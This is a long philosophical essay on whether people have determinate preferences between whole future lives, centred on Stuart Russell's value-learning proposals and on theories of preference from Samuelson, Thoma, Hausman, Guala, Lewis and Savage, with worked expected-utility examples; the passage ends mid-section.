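# Do People Have Determinate Preferences? Whole Lives, Incompletely Specified Options and Value Learning

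## Russell's claim that people have preferences between future lives

A preference is a person's ranking of one thing above another. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, philosophers use them in accounts of rational choice, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want machines to learn what people prefer and act on it. They usually assume that the ranking exists before anyone looks for it. That is easier to accept for two kinds of pizza than for two careers, where a person may hesitate for months without knowing whether she is discovering an answer or making one up.

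Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses such a case in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on how people can keep control of advanced AI. A career counsellor offers Alice, who is about to graduate from high school, a choice between "librarian" and "coal miner", and she replies that she is uncertain which she prefers. On page 236 Russell calls this reply quite reasonable, since Alice does not know where she would work, who her colleagues would be or what the rest of her life would be like. He remarks that some choices are so incomplete that they "barely qualify as choices at all".

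An option is anything a person can choose. "Librarian" is an incompletely specified option, because its description leaves open matters that Alice cares about. A completion is one fully detailed way such an option could turn out. In one completion, Alice runs a village library for forty years. In another, the town closes the library when she is thirty, and she retrains as a nurse. Russell explains in a note on page 301 that to answer the counsellor's question, Alice would have to compare two probability distributions over complete futures, one for each starting career, assuming she acts as well as possible in every one of those futures.

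A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Russell explains the need for it by comparing a certain ten million dollars with a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The second option is worth one dollar more on average, yet he would take the first and expects most readers to do the same. Daniel Bernoulli, an eighteenth-century mathematician, explained such choices by supposing that people weigh utility rather than money, and that extra money adds less and less utility. Nobody can observe utility directly, so an observer has to infer it from preferences. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this is possible if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, because there is then a utility function whose expected value her choices maximize. One of these axioms, transitivity, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to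 C also prefer A to C.

Value learning means building machines that use evidence to work out what people want, instead of giving the machines a fixed objective. This is why a computer scientist needs a theory of preference.

### The test of the two films

Russell does not deny in *Human Compatible* that real people break the axioms in systematic ways. He argues that they do so because the problem of living well is too large for human brains (p. 26). A person cares about her whole future, her children and grandchildren, and other people living now or later, yet she cannot even find the right moves in chess. He later estimates that a lifetime contains about twenty trillion choices of muscle movement. On this view, a bad decision is a sign of limited computing power, and the preferences behind it may still be consistent.

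Russell claims that an adult has "roughly consistent preferences over future lives". He explains this with a thought experiment in which Alice watches two films, each showing a life she might lead in enough detail and breadth to amount to a virtual experience of it. Russell holds that she could then say which life she prefers, or that she is indifferent.

Each film shows a single completion of a career. If Alice prefers the life in the library film to the life in the mine film, she has ranked those two lives but not yet the two careers, each of which could turn out in countless other ways.

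Russell admits that nobody could carry out the experiment, but he expects that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the films had filled in every detail. Alice might not be able to predict her verdict from a plot summary. Still, Russell writes, "there is an answer to the actual question, based on who you are now" (p. 237). This is his strongest claim, because it bases the answer on Alice as she is now, before she has seen either film.

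Russell's test allows a viewer only to prefer one life or to be indifferent between the two. If she is indifferent, she ranks them as exactly equal, so any small improvement to one, such as a slightly shorter commute, would make her prefer it. But she might prefer neither life, even after the improvement. Her preferences would then be incomplete, a possibility that Russell's wording excludes and that he gives no argument for excluding.

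Russell has two reasons for considering preferences between whole lives. The first is that smaller options, such as "librarian", are vague. The second is that, in his view, rationality does not require people to value a life by summing the rewards in it, as standard mathematical models do (p. 240). He imagines a woman, Harriet, choosing between two sequences of pleasure, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. The first has the larger sum, but she may simply prefer the second. If so, adding up her ratings of the moments would not give her ranking of the sequences.

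Even a whole life may be too small a unit, because preferences in Russell's sense cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. That includes events after her death and in the lives of strangers. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) therefore refers to "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

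### What Alice does not know

If Alice already has a preference, Russell has to explain why she cannot state it. He compares her case to his own uncertainty about durian, a fruit that some people rank above all others and some compare to sewage. He deliberately avoided tasting one before the book came out, and he does not know which group he belongs to. He could find out by eating some durian or by comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters, but not by thinking about it. Russell calls this epistemic uncertainty, meaning that there is a fact about his preference that he does not know.

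The other kind of uncertainty about one's own preferences comes from limits on computation. A Go player can see two positions in full and still be unable to tell which she prefers, because she cannot work out all the consequences.

Alice suffers from both. She does not know how she would feel about coal dust compared with book dust, and she struggles to work out how she might make the best of each career. She also faces ordinary uncertainty about the world, such as whether the local mine will stay open.

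In each case, Alice has failed to find something out. Russell does not list the possibility that she hesitates because there is nothing yet to find out, and his two analogies make that possibility easy to overlook. The rules of Go define winning, so one position can be better than another whether or not a player sees it. Alice has no such rules for lives unless her preferences supply them. The durian analogy is closer, since whether someone likes durian depends on how that person reacts to it. But tasting durian produces one short reaction, while comparing two lives would require weighing work against friendship and health against achievement. It takes a further argument to show that Alice's preferences already determine how much each of these counts.

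Russell makes the same assumption in a note on page 314, where he observes that uncertainty about what one likes is formally equivalent to uncertainty about the world. He can say that he certainly likes likable things and is unsure only whether durian is one of them. He calls this a trick that relocates the uncertainty. The mathematics is sound, but the trick works only if durian is already either likable or not likable to him before he tastes it.

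Russell discovered after writing the chapter that the philosopher Laurie Paul had used the durian for the same purpose in 2014. He reports that Paul considers this kind of uncertainty a fatal problem for decision theory, and that another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, disagrees.

### Choices as evidence

People can be mistaken about their preferences as well as unsure of them. Harriet is convinced that she would hate durian and avoids it, until somebody slips a piece into her fruit salad and she loves it. *Human Compatible*'s main conclusion about choice, drawn from cases like hers and Alice's, is that choices between incompletely described options provide "indirect evidence of underlying preferences" but do not constitute those preferences (p. 236). If Alice picks the library, that does not make it true that she prefers a librarian's life, because she may have guessed or misjudged the mine.

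Skilled people also act in ways that give misleading evidence of their preferences. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost his match against the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, but it would be absurd to conclude that he wanted to lose.

A critic who identifies preference with choice could reply that Harriet did prefer to avoid durian, and that her preference changed at the first bite. Russell distinguishes preference change from what he calls preference update, in which a person learns more about preferences she already has, and he holds that Harriet updated. The distinction is natural for a fruit, because her taste buds and genes were in place all along. It is much less clear what would separate the two for a career, because years in a library may reveal a love of quiet or create one.

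Russell still connects preferences to choice. On page 177 he writes that if a preference had no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice, it would probably be meaningless to say that it exists. His example of the two films also involves a hypothetical choice. He objects only to inferring preferences directly from the poorly informed choices that people actually face. He leaves open whether a fully informed choice would be the preference itself or only excellent evidence of it, and theories of preference differ on this.

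### Russell's concessions

Russell grants that speaking of preferences at all is an "idealization", and that real people depart from it in more than one respect. For example, nobody is born with adult preferences, so preferences must change over time (p. 174). Under the heading "Do Humans Really Have Preferences?" (p. 235), he answers yes in the sense that there are futures people would like and futures they would rather avoid, such as near-term extinction. But he says things become "much murkier" once one asks in detail how people would prefer their lives to go.

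Some of the uncertainty about which future life a person prefers is only ignorance, but two remarks elsewhere in *Human Compatible* suggest that some preferences are themselves indefinite. Russell writes that preference update can perhaps "add definiteness" to preferences that were weakly held and provisional. A note on page 317 suggests extending his models to a Harriet whose preferences about some aspect of the world "have not yet been formed". If a preference has not yet been formed, who Harriet is now does not determine what she prefers. These remarks are compatible with Russell's claim that people have preferences between future lives if most pairs of lives have an answer and some do not, but he never says how many pairs lack one.

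### Four claims that can stand or fall apart

Russell presents his view as a single position. It contains at least four claims:

- People have preferences.
- These preferences are determinate. For any two future lives there is a fact about which one the person prefers, or the fact that they are equal for her, whether or not anyone knows it.
- The proper objects of preference are whole future lives, and not careers, pizzas or single moments.
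- Choices between incompletely specified options are evidence of preferences and do not constitute them.

The claim that preferences exist is the safest of the four, but it implies very little. In particular, it doesn't imply that preferences are determinate. Alice surely prefers either career to being tortured, but she can have that preference, and thousands like it, even if there is no fact about how she ranks a contented librarian's life against an adventurous miner's.

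Whole lives could also be the right objects of preference even if people don't rank every pair of them. Or people's preferences between lives could depend on their preferences about small things, such as pain, company and interesting work, rather than the reverse. Perhaps people have firm preferences about these small things and put together a ranking of lives only when someone asks for one.

Russell's examples give the strongest support to the claim about evidence, since fruit salads and losing moves show that choices can mislead. But that claim does not imply that preferences are determinate. Alice's choice could equally be poor evidence of a complete ranking or decent evidence of an incomplete one.

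### Why the claim matters for machines

Russell's interest in all this is practical. In what he calls the standard model of AI, engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. He thinks this is dangerous because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. *Human Compatible* offers three principles in its place, on page 173:

1. A machine should have a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
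2. It should start out not knowing for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about their preferences should come, in the end, from their behaviour.

The uncertainty is meant to make the machine safe. If a person reaches for the off switch, the machine treats this as evidence that it was about to do something she does not want, so it has a reason to let her switch it off. Russell's later paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* adds that one can average this uncertainty away and recover a fixed objective only if no further evidence about the person's preferences will ever arrive.

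Russell reads "behaviour" broadly. In his 2022 essay he counts inaction, commands, permissions, artifacts and social structures as evidence of people's preferences. He also counts books, and explained in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* that a machine could form general expectations about people from novels and then refine them for an individual who turns out to be a vegan.

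Russell also deliberately uses "preferences" instead of "values". In a reply printed in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that nobody he knows in the field wants to put one universal set of human values into a machine. He proposes instead that machines should predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer.

That proposal depends on the claim that people's preferences are determinate. If Alice has a preference she cannot state, a machine can gather evidence about it and may even come to predict her verdict better than she can. But if she has no preference, no evidence will reveal one, and the first principle does not determine what the machine should do.

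Russell discusses a related difficulty on page 27. A man prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage, so whatever a robot serves, he would rather have another. Russell answers that the robot can satisfy only the consistent part of the man's preferences, for example by serving any pizza at all if he prefers all three to going hungry. Unlike this man, who has too many preferences to satisfy at once, Alice may have too few.

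How much this threatens the proposal depends on what the machine is for. Russell acknowledges that his claim about future lives may be stronger than he needs. To keep machines from causing a catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when it is described in great detail, and hardly anyone doubts that they can. Advising Alice on her career requires much more than that.

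## What kind of fact a preference might be

Whether Alice can have a preference she can't state depends on what a preference is. If it is something she does, she has none until she acts, but if it is a mental state or a standing tendency to choose one way, she may have it while she is still hesitating. Economists and philosophers have argued about this since the late nineteenth century. Most of them wanted to know whether economics should study behaviour or minds, but their answers also determine when the sentence "Alice prefers the library to the mine" can be true.

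### Preference as a pattern of choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson tried to base the theory of consumer demand on people's choices, without appealing to anything hidden such as pleasure, utility or desire. He showed that the standard theory needs only a simple restriction on what people choose, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this restriction, someone who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the second over the first.

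Many economists took Samuelson to mean that a preference is just a pattern of choices. Guala (2019) notes in *Preferences* that historians now dispute whether he went that far. A milder reading, on which choices are only evidence of preferences, has always existed alongside the strict one. This reading agrees with Russell, but it doesn't explain what the choices are evidence of.

On the strict reading, Alice prefers the library to the mine if she takes the library when she could have had the mine. Until she has faced that choice, there is no fact about which she prefers.

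Samuelson's theory was about consumers who know exactly what is on offer. Once people can be ignorant or mistaken, their choices no longer show what they prefer. Guala gives an example with two diners:

- Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli.
- Vincent prefers Pizza Bella Napoli and believes both are open, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli.

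The two men do the same thing but have opposite preferences. To tell them apart, an observer has to know what each man believes. She can infer beliefs from behaviour, but only if she already knows the preferences. Defining both in terms of behaviour is therefore circular, and the same circularity limits what a machine can infer by watching people.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference despite this. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists must take account of beliefs, but uses them only to describe a person's options. On this approach, Tony chose among the places he believed he could go to, rather than between two open restaurants. Vesuvio was not one of those places, so we cannot infer from his choice how he ranks it. Thoma calls this "limited mentalism" because it takes account of beliefs but still treats preference as choice.

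In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) also counts choices that a person would make but has not made. On her version of the theory, to prefer one outcome to another is, roughly, to choose it over the other or to be someone who would. Alice can therefore prefer the library before she chooses, if she would choose it.

Thoma leaves the causes of choice in a black box, but she does not want to revive the old behaviourist suspicion of minds. People choose in many ways, including from habit, on impulse, out of duty and after long calculation, and the same mathematics also fits the behaviour of rats and pigeons. A theory that doesn't specify the causes of choice can cover all of these cases.

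Her critics think that she has either conceded too much or explained too little. Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that if beliefs help to define the options, nobody can tell from Tony's behaviour what he was choosing between. He adds that a hypothetical choice is really a prediction, and that anyone making it must assume the person already tends to choose one way, given certain beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects three strategies for rehabilitating the theory.

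Hausman's objection to hypothetical choice is the important one for Alice. If she would choose the library, it is natural to ask what about her makes this true. Thoma can decline to answer, since economists often don't need to know, but someone who wants to know whether Alice already has a preference has to answer it.

### Preference as a mental state

Hausman holds that a preference is an evaluation in a person's mind. It is comparative, because it ranks one thing against another, and subjective, because it ranks things as the person understands them. It is also total, meaning it takes in everything that affects her choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. If Alice ranks the mine above the library for its pay, that is only a partial evaluation. She prefers the mine if she still ranks it higher once the danger, the company and her promise to her grandmother have all had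 their effect.

Evaluations of this kind combine with beliefs to cause choices, so they can exist before any choice. They can also concern things a person never gets to choose. A voter chooses how to vote, but she also prefers one candidate to win, and Hausman argues that her preference about who wins explains her vote.

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend unobservable states such as evaluations against economists who might distrust them. Physicists accept electromagnetic fields, which nobody has seen, because their best theories refer to them, and Dietrich and List think economists have the same kind of reason to accept preferences and beliefs. They favour a form of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, with beliefs representing the world and preferences motivating action.

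Functionalism does not require a human brain. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, applies it to AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero came to value its queen more than its knights, in the sense that it generally protects the queen and gives it up only when that helps to win the game.

This view allows Alice to have an undiscovered preference but doesn't guarantee that she has one. Hausman says that a complete and consistent ranking of everything a person might face would be a remarkable intellectual achievement, and that people do not have one. He regards economists' talk of complete preferences as an idealization, which does little harm when someone is choosing from a shortlist of cars. A total evaluation need not be careful. It may rest on a whim, and the person may abandon it as soon as they think about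 it. So Alice has a preference if she has ranked the two careers, however hastily, but there may be no evaluation to discover if she has never weighed the coal dust against the better pay.

Thoma raises a related objection. She may prefer coffee to tea on most mornings and tea to coffee before a stressful meeting. To keep such preferences consistent, a decision theorist has to include the circumstances in the options, so that an option might be coffee in the morning, on a day when she is not running late, with enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate attitude to each of these detailed options. She thinks they are usually moved by something less specific, such as a desire for coffee. *Reply to Hausman* (Thoma 2023) adds that the best explanations of choice will mostly involve evaluations of particular aspects of an option rather than of the whole option.

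Hausman answers that people's actual choices are described in no more detail than their desires, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer a behavioural theory. That seems right, but the problem remains for Russell, because a film of an entire life is about as detailed as an option can be. If Thoma is right about what goes on in people's minds, Alice has attitudes to quiet, danger, money and company, but has no stored verdict on either film. It might still be true that she would choose the library film if she saw both.

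### Preference as a disposition

That possibility is easiest to understand if preferences are dispositions. Salt is soluble even in the packet, because its makeup is such that it will dissolve if put in water. In general, a thing is disposed to do B in circumstances C if its causal properties make it do B when C occurs. Guala argues that preferences are dispositions of this kind, and that C includes what the chooser believes. Tony is disposed to go to Vesuvio if he believes it is open, and he keeps that disposition on the night he eats elsewhere.

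Guala argues that preferences are not behaviour, because they depend on beliefs. He also argues that they are not always mental, because very different mechanisms can underlie the same disposition. Suppose pepperoni pizza once made Tony ill, and he has refused it three times since. Once his stomach turned, once he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and the last time he refused out of habit. It is still correct to say that Tony has a single preference against pepperoni pizza.

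The mechanisms differ even more between kinds of chooser. Guala imagines someone comparing three cars on comfort, speed and price. To save effort, she compares them two at a time and picks whichever car wins on more counts. For some sets of cars, she will prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Psychology explains this cycle, and she could escape it by thinking harder about how much speed matters to her. A hiring committee of three can produce the same kind of cycle by voting on candidates two at a time, even though each member ranks the candidates consistently. Because psychology does not explain the cycle in this case, the committee would have to change its voting rules to escape it.

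Biologists also attribute preferences to animals. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water respond in a regular way to the amount of work required, and researchers can plot their responses as a demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one.

Functionalists such as Dietrich and List could accept nearly all of this and call the dispositions mental. Guala admits the disagreement is partly about words. He objects to calling the dispositions mental because no single science of the mind seems likely to explain people, crabs, robots and committees. Hausman has since conceded that his own account is only about human preferences. The dispute matters little for Alice, because she is human.

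A disposition can exist before anything triggers it, which clarifies Russell's claim that the answer about Alice depends on who she is now. She prefers the library film if her present character and tastes would lead her to choose it after watching both.

But not everything that would happen reflects a disposition of the relevant kind. A tossed coin would land on one side or the other, yet nothing about the coin as it lies on the table favours heads. Alice may be similar. Suppose she would choose the library if she saw the library film last, and the mine if she saw the mine film last. She would then be certain to choose one of them, but she would have no disposition to choose the library over the mine as such. Psychologists have found that people's answers sometimes shift with how a question is put. Anyone who says that Alice already has a preference therefore has to specify the circumstances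 that would reveal it and show that irrelevant changes in them would not reverse the result. Russell describes the films in general terms and does not discuss their order, their editing or Alice's mood.

Russell, Thoma and Guala all connect preferences to choices that a person might never make. For Thoma, Alice's preference for the library is just the fact that she would choose it. For Guala, that fact follows from a real property of Alice, which a scientist could investigate. Russell's remark tying preferences to actual or hypothetical choices is compatible with either view, because he says only what a preference must be able to do. But his appeals to who Alice is now, and to the DNA of durian lovers, sound closer to Guala's view.

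### Preference as part of the best interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis began from the position of an outsider trying to make sense of someone. In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. She has to assign his beliefs and desires together, so that he comes out as a person who mostly believes what his evidence supports and acts for reasons. She cannot settle either one first and then infer the other from his behaviour.

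This offers a way out of the behaviourist's circularity. A single visit to Bella Napoli fits Tony's and Vincent's preferences equally well, but a year of visits, complaints, recommendations and telephone calls to check opening hours will probably fit only one set. Lewis thought decision theory was a tidier form of common sense about people, and Thoma quotes his description of it as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

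On this view, Alice prefers the library if the best overall interpretation of her includes that preference. She can have the preference before she chooses, since an interpreter can already draw on much that she has said and done, and she can have it even when she denies it.

Davidson held that an interpreter must find a person's preferences largely consistent to find any preferences at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* reports that he compared preference to length. If one stick could be longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, it would be unclear what "longer" meant. Davidson thought the same of "preferred to". He would look for a better description of what the man with circular preferences among pizzas wants, which might be a different pizza from the one he has.

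The comparison is less convincing for preferences than for sticks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even cyclical preferences can be connected to choice in basic ways. For example, an observer can understand each choice Guala's car buyer makes, and predict which of two cars she will take, without first making her ranking consistent.

Two interpreters might explain everything about Alice equally well, one by supposing that she cares a little more about quiet than about money, and the other by supposing the reverse. If the best interpretation is what makes claims about her preferences true, then in this case there is no fact about whether she cares more about quiet or money. Lewis was reluctant to accept this. He thought that if two perfect but conflicting interpretations ever turned up, philosophers must have overlooked some constraint on interpretation, though he offered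 this as a statement of faith. Davidson was more willing to accept some indeterminacy.

Examining Alice's brain might not break the tie. Petersen observes that inspecting a machine's state is usually not enough to tell what the machine values. The same pattern of activity could occur in systems with different goals, depending on what the pattern is connected to and how the system has come to use it. If this is also true of brains, an interpreter has to look at Alice's whole life, which may not settle whether she prefers quiet or money.

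The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of gaps in a person's preferences. She could fill some gaps in only one way, usually by learning or reflecting more, and others in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Russell treats Alice's hesitation as the first kind, but on an interpretivist view it could easily be the second.

### Whether there are values at all

A more radical position is that nothing makes it true that Alice prefers the library, because human values do not exist as separate things. Its proponents accept that she can sincerely say "I prefer the library", but they doubt that anything deeper and more stable produces the statement.

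One argument for this view is that values are descriptions, which depend on who is describing. A hiker might call a ridge one mountain while a surveyor with better instruments calls it three. Similarly, one psychologist might explain a person's behaviour with a handful of values and another with a long list of drives and fears, and it may be pointless to ask which list is in the person. Another argument is that nobody can separate values from the rest of the mind. A person can delete a music file or give it to a friend, but she cannot remove her love of quiet without changing her memories, habits and moods.

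Sceptics also cite evidence that people's values are poor predictors of their behaviour. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students across campus to give a talk, on a route that took them past a man who seemed to need help. About 63 percent of the students with time to spare stopped to help him, compared with about 10 percent of those in a hurry. In their book *The Person and the Situation*, Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett reviewed research on how well character traits or past conduct predict what someone will do in a new situation. They put the upper limit at a correlation of about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

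These findings are a good reason not to infer a person's preferences from the ideals she professes, but they are weaker evidence against her having preferences at all. A student who is late has different options from one who is early, because stopping to help now means keeping an audience waiting. He may all along have had a single ranking, though an unflattering one for a future minister, with punctuality above helping and helping above strolling. The comparison with the ridge is also weaker than it looks, because which of two points marked on a map is higher does not depend on the observer, even if the number of mountains does.

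The argument from separation depends on what kind of thing a value is supposed to be. If a value has to be an object that could be taken out of a person and copied into a machine, there are probably no values. Neither Guala nor Lewis needs values to be like that. But the sceptic is right that a statement can accurately sum up what Alice usually does without extending to cases far outside her experience. "Alice likes quiet" may describe eighteen years of her behaviour very well and still imply nothing definite about whether she would like forty years in a village library.

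### Values in the brain

Some sceptics say that values exist only if scientists can locate them in the brain. Neuroscientists have looked, and they disagree about what they found. Much of the disagreement is about the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes.

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known evidence for a store of values in the brain. They let monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts and used each monkey's choices to calculate how much of one juice was worth as much to it as a given amount of another. They also recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. Some neurons fired more strongly the more valuable an offered juice was to the monkey, and others tracked the value of the juice it chose. This activity did not depend on where the offers appeared on the screen or how the monkey had to move.

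Such recordings show only that the activity and the value are correlated. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported changing monkeys' choices by stimulating the area. A weak electric current raised the apparent value of individual offers and shifted choices in a predictable direction. A strong current disrupted the valuation and comparison of offers and made choices more erratic.

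Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disagree that the orbitofrontal cortex, or any other brain area, stores values by default. In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2021), they point out that an animal can choose as if it were comparing values on a common scale without computing any. It might use rules of thumb, or learn directly which action to take in which situation. The activity of neurons involved in these processes could still correlate with value, because value is correlated with so much else that matters to an animal making a choice.

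The stimulation experiment is harder to explain in this way than the recordings are, because it shows that the orbitofrontal cortex helps cause choices rather than only reflecting them. But a current that makes an animal more likely to choose a juice could be acting on either a learned rule or a stored number.

Preferences could be real whichever side is right. A disposition does not need a location of its own, though Guala suspects that the search for utility in the brain rests on the thought that it could hardly be anywhere else. A firm's solvency, for example, depends on all its debts and assets together and is not located in any one part of the firm. Tony's preference against pepperoni pizza could likewise depend on his stomach, memory and habits together, without being located in any single neuron. The hiring committee also prefers one candidate to another, although it has no brain of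 its own.

Finding that the brain stores values would not settle Alice's case either. The monkeys in these experiments chose repeatedly between a few drops of different juices and tasted their choice within seconds. A brain could store an exact value for each juice without containing any ranking of a librarian's life against a miner's.

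## How preferences between whole lives relate to choices between incompletely specified options

Alice has to choose between careers, and each career could lead to many different lives. Even if Russell is right that she already ranks all of those lives, she still has to work out from that ranking what to tell the career counsellor. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, has a standard rule for this.

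### The value of a career

The expected utility rule treats an option as the set of its completions. The option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its completions, each multiplied by the probability that the option will turn out that way. On the standard view, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Real careers have countless completions, but two for each are enough to show how the rule works. Suppose Alice's utilities are:

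- 10 for an absorbing life as a librarian
- 2 for a dull life as a librarian
- 8 for a life as a miner in which the mine stays open
- 0 for a life as a miner in which the mine closes

She thinks that a librarian's life would be absorbing with probability 0.5, and that the mine will stay open with probability 0.6. The library is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and the mine is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8, so she should choose the library.

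Then a librarian tells her that much of the job consists of chasing overdue books, and she lowers the probability of an absorbing life to 0.3. The library is now worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, and the mine is still worth 4.8. She now chooses the mine, as she would at any probability below 0.35, although she values all four lives exactly as before. Anyone who inferred her preferences between lives directly from her choice of career would wrongly conclude that she had come to like mining more.

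The calculation depends on the distances between Alice's ratings of the lives as well as their order. If she gave 9.5 to the open mine and 1 to the closed one, the order would be the same, but the mine would be worth 6.1, more than the library's original 6. So even if she had watched films of all four lives and ranked them, nobody could work out from the ranking alone which career she should choose. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured such distances with gambles. A utility of 8 for the open mine means that Alice is indifferent between that life for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the absorbing library life and a 0.2 chance of the closed mine. Russell's test with two films does not supply this information, but his later phrase about preferences among lotteries over complete futures covers it.

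The rule also needs a utility for every completion. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that the rule gives no answer if Alice has no ranking of some of the lives.

### Working backwards from a choice

An observer usually has the opposite problem, because she sees the choice and wants to infer the preferences between whole lives. Suppose a second student, Beth, has the same preferences as Alice except that she swaps the two best lives. Both students now think that a librarian's life would be absorbing with probability 0.9, and that the mine will stay open with probability 0.5.

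| | Alice | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing library life | 10 | 8 |
| Dull library life | 2 | 2 |
| Mine stays open | 8 | 10 |
| Mine closes | 0 | 0 |
| Value of "librarian" | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| Value of "coal miner" | 4 | 5 |

Both choose the library job, but they disagree about which life is best. Of the four lives, Beth most prefers being a miner in a mine that stays open. She takes the library job because she doubts that the mine will last.

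Each student's choice shows only that, given her beliefs, the average value of the library lives is higher for her than the average value of the mining lives. Very many sets of utilities satisfy this inequality, and watching either student make the same choice again with the same beliefs would not rule any of them out.

An observer could learn more from choices at other probabilities. Suppose the mine wins a long contract and both students now think it will stay open with probability 0.8. Alice still takes the library, which is worth 9.2 to her, over the mine, which is worth 6.4. Beth switches to the mine, which is now worth 8 to her, because the library is worth only 7.4. She would choose the mine at any probability above 0.74. Alice would choose the library even if the mine were certain to stay open, because the mine would then be worth only 8 to her. A more direct method would be to offer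 each student a choice between the two best lives, or something close to them, such as a mining job with guaranteed work for life and a library job known to be absorbing. With enough choices between gambles on the four lives, at known probabilities, an observer could work out each student's utilities, apart from the arbitrary choice of a zero and a unit.

The observer rarely knows the probabilities. If Beth distrusts the mining company and puts the chance of survival at only 0.7 after the contract, the mine is worth 7 to her, so she stays with the library and her choices match Alice's again. As with the two diners, Tony and Vincent, the observer has to find out Beth's beliefs before she can infer her preferences. Most people also choose a first career only once, so the observer sees their choice at only one set of probabilities.

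The example supports Russell's claim that such choices are only evidence of preferences between lives. But it also shows that Alice and Beth both prefer being a librarian to being a coal miner. This preference between incompletely specified options is real, and Russell claims only that it is not the underlying one. On the standard rule, it follows from their utilities and beliefs together.

### Savage and the problem of small worlds

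The statistician Leonard Savage tried to recover both beliefs and utilities from choices. In the theory he set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a state is a way the world could be, a consequence is something that could happen to the person, and an act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Gaifman and Liu go through his omelette example in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a man has to break a sixth, which may be rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelette in the state where the egg is good and ruins the other five in the state where it is rotten. If he breaks it into a saucer first, he gets a six-egg omelette in the first state and a five-egg omelette in the second, but has a saucer to wash in both.

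Savage proved that if a person's preferences between acts obey seven axioms, then there are probabilities for the states and utilities for the consequences such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities describe her own beliefs and need not match any frequency in the world.

The proof concerns someone whose options are completely specified. Savage wanted a state to describe every relevant aspect of the world, and a consequence to include anything the person could possibly care about. Taken to its limit, this means that "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life", which is how to live. Savage called this an extreme idealization and admitted that it was highly unrealistic. He added in a footnote that he had in mind people mature enough to choose a policy for the rest of their lives, not newborn babies. *サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園,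 2000), a Japanese commentary on the passage, suggests that someone could come close to making this single decision by adopting a guiding principle and consulting it at every later choice.

Real people make isolated decisions, and Savage asked when it is safe to treat them as isolated. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible or keep the money. The outcome he calls "owning a convertible" is really another gamble, even though his three options seem definite. The convertible is fragile, and it will be worth the trouble only if he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm and scenic. If he or one of his family falls ill, he will wish he had the cash. If prices are about to rise steeply, he will be glad he spent it on a car.

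Savage called the simplified description a small world and the full one the grand world. The consequences in a small world are acts in the grand world. For example, the counsellor offers Alice "librarian" as a consequence, but in the grand world it is an act, a gamble over all the lives she could lead as a librarian.

Cash prizes add a further complication because the winner still has to decide how to spend the money. Savage suggested letting the best of the available acts represent them all. Russell does the same in his note on Alice, where he assumes she will act as well as possible in every future. This assumption makes the theory simpler but less accurate. If Alice would stay in a dying mining town out of loyalty to her friends, the mine is worth less to her than the rule implies, because the rule assumes she would leave in time.

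### How a coarse description can give the wrong probabilities

Savage found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still yield probabilities that differ from those of the grand world. He had hoped that a good small world would give the same probabilities as the grand one, along with the right utilities.

A bet shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice has become a miner and still thinks the mine will close with probability 0.4. A friend lets her choose between receiving £1,000 if the mine stays open and receiving £1,000 if it closes. The money will add 1 to the utility of her life if the mine stays open, since she will have a wage, and 3 if it closes. A bet on the mine staying open is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to her, and a bet on closure is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so she bets on closure.

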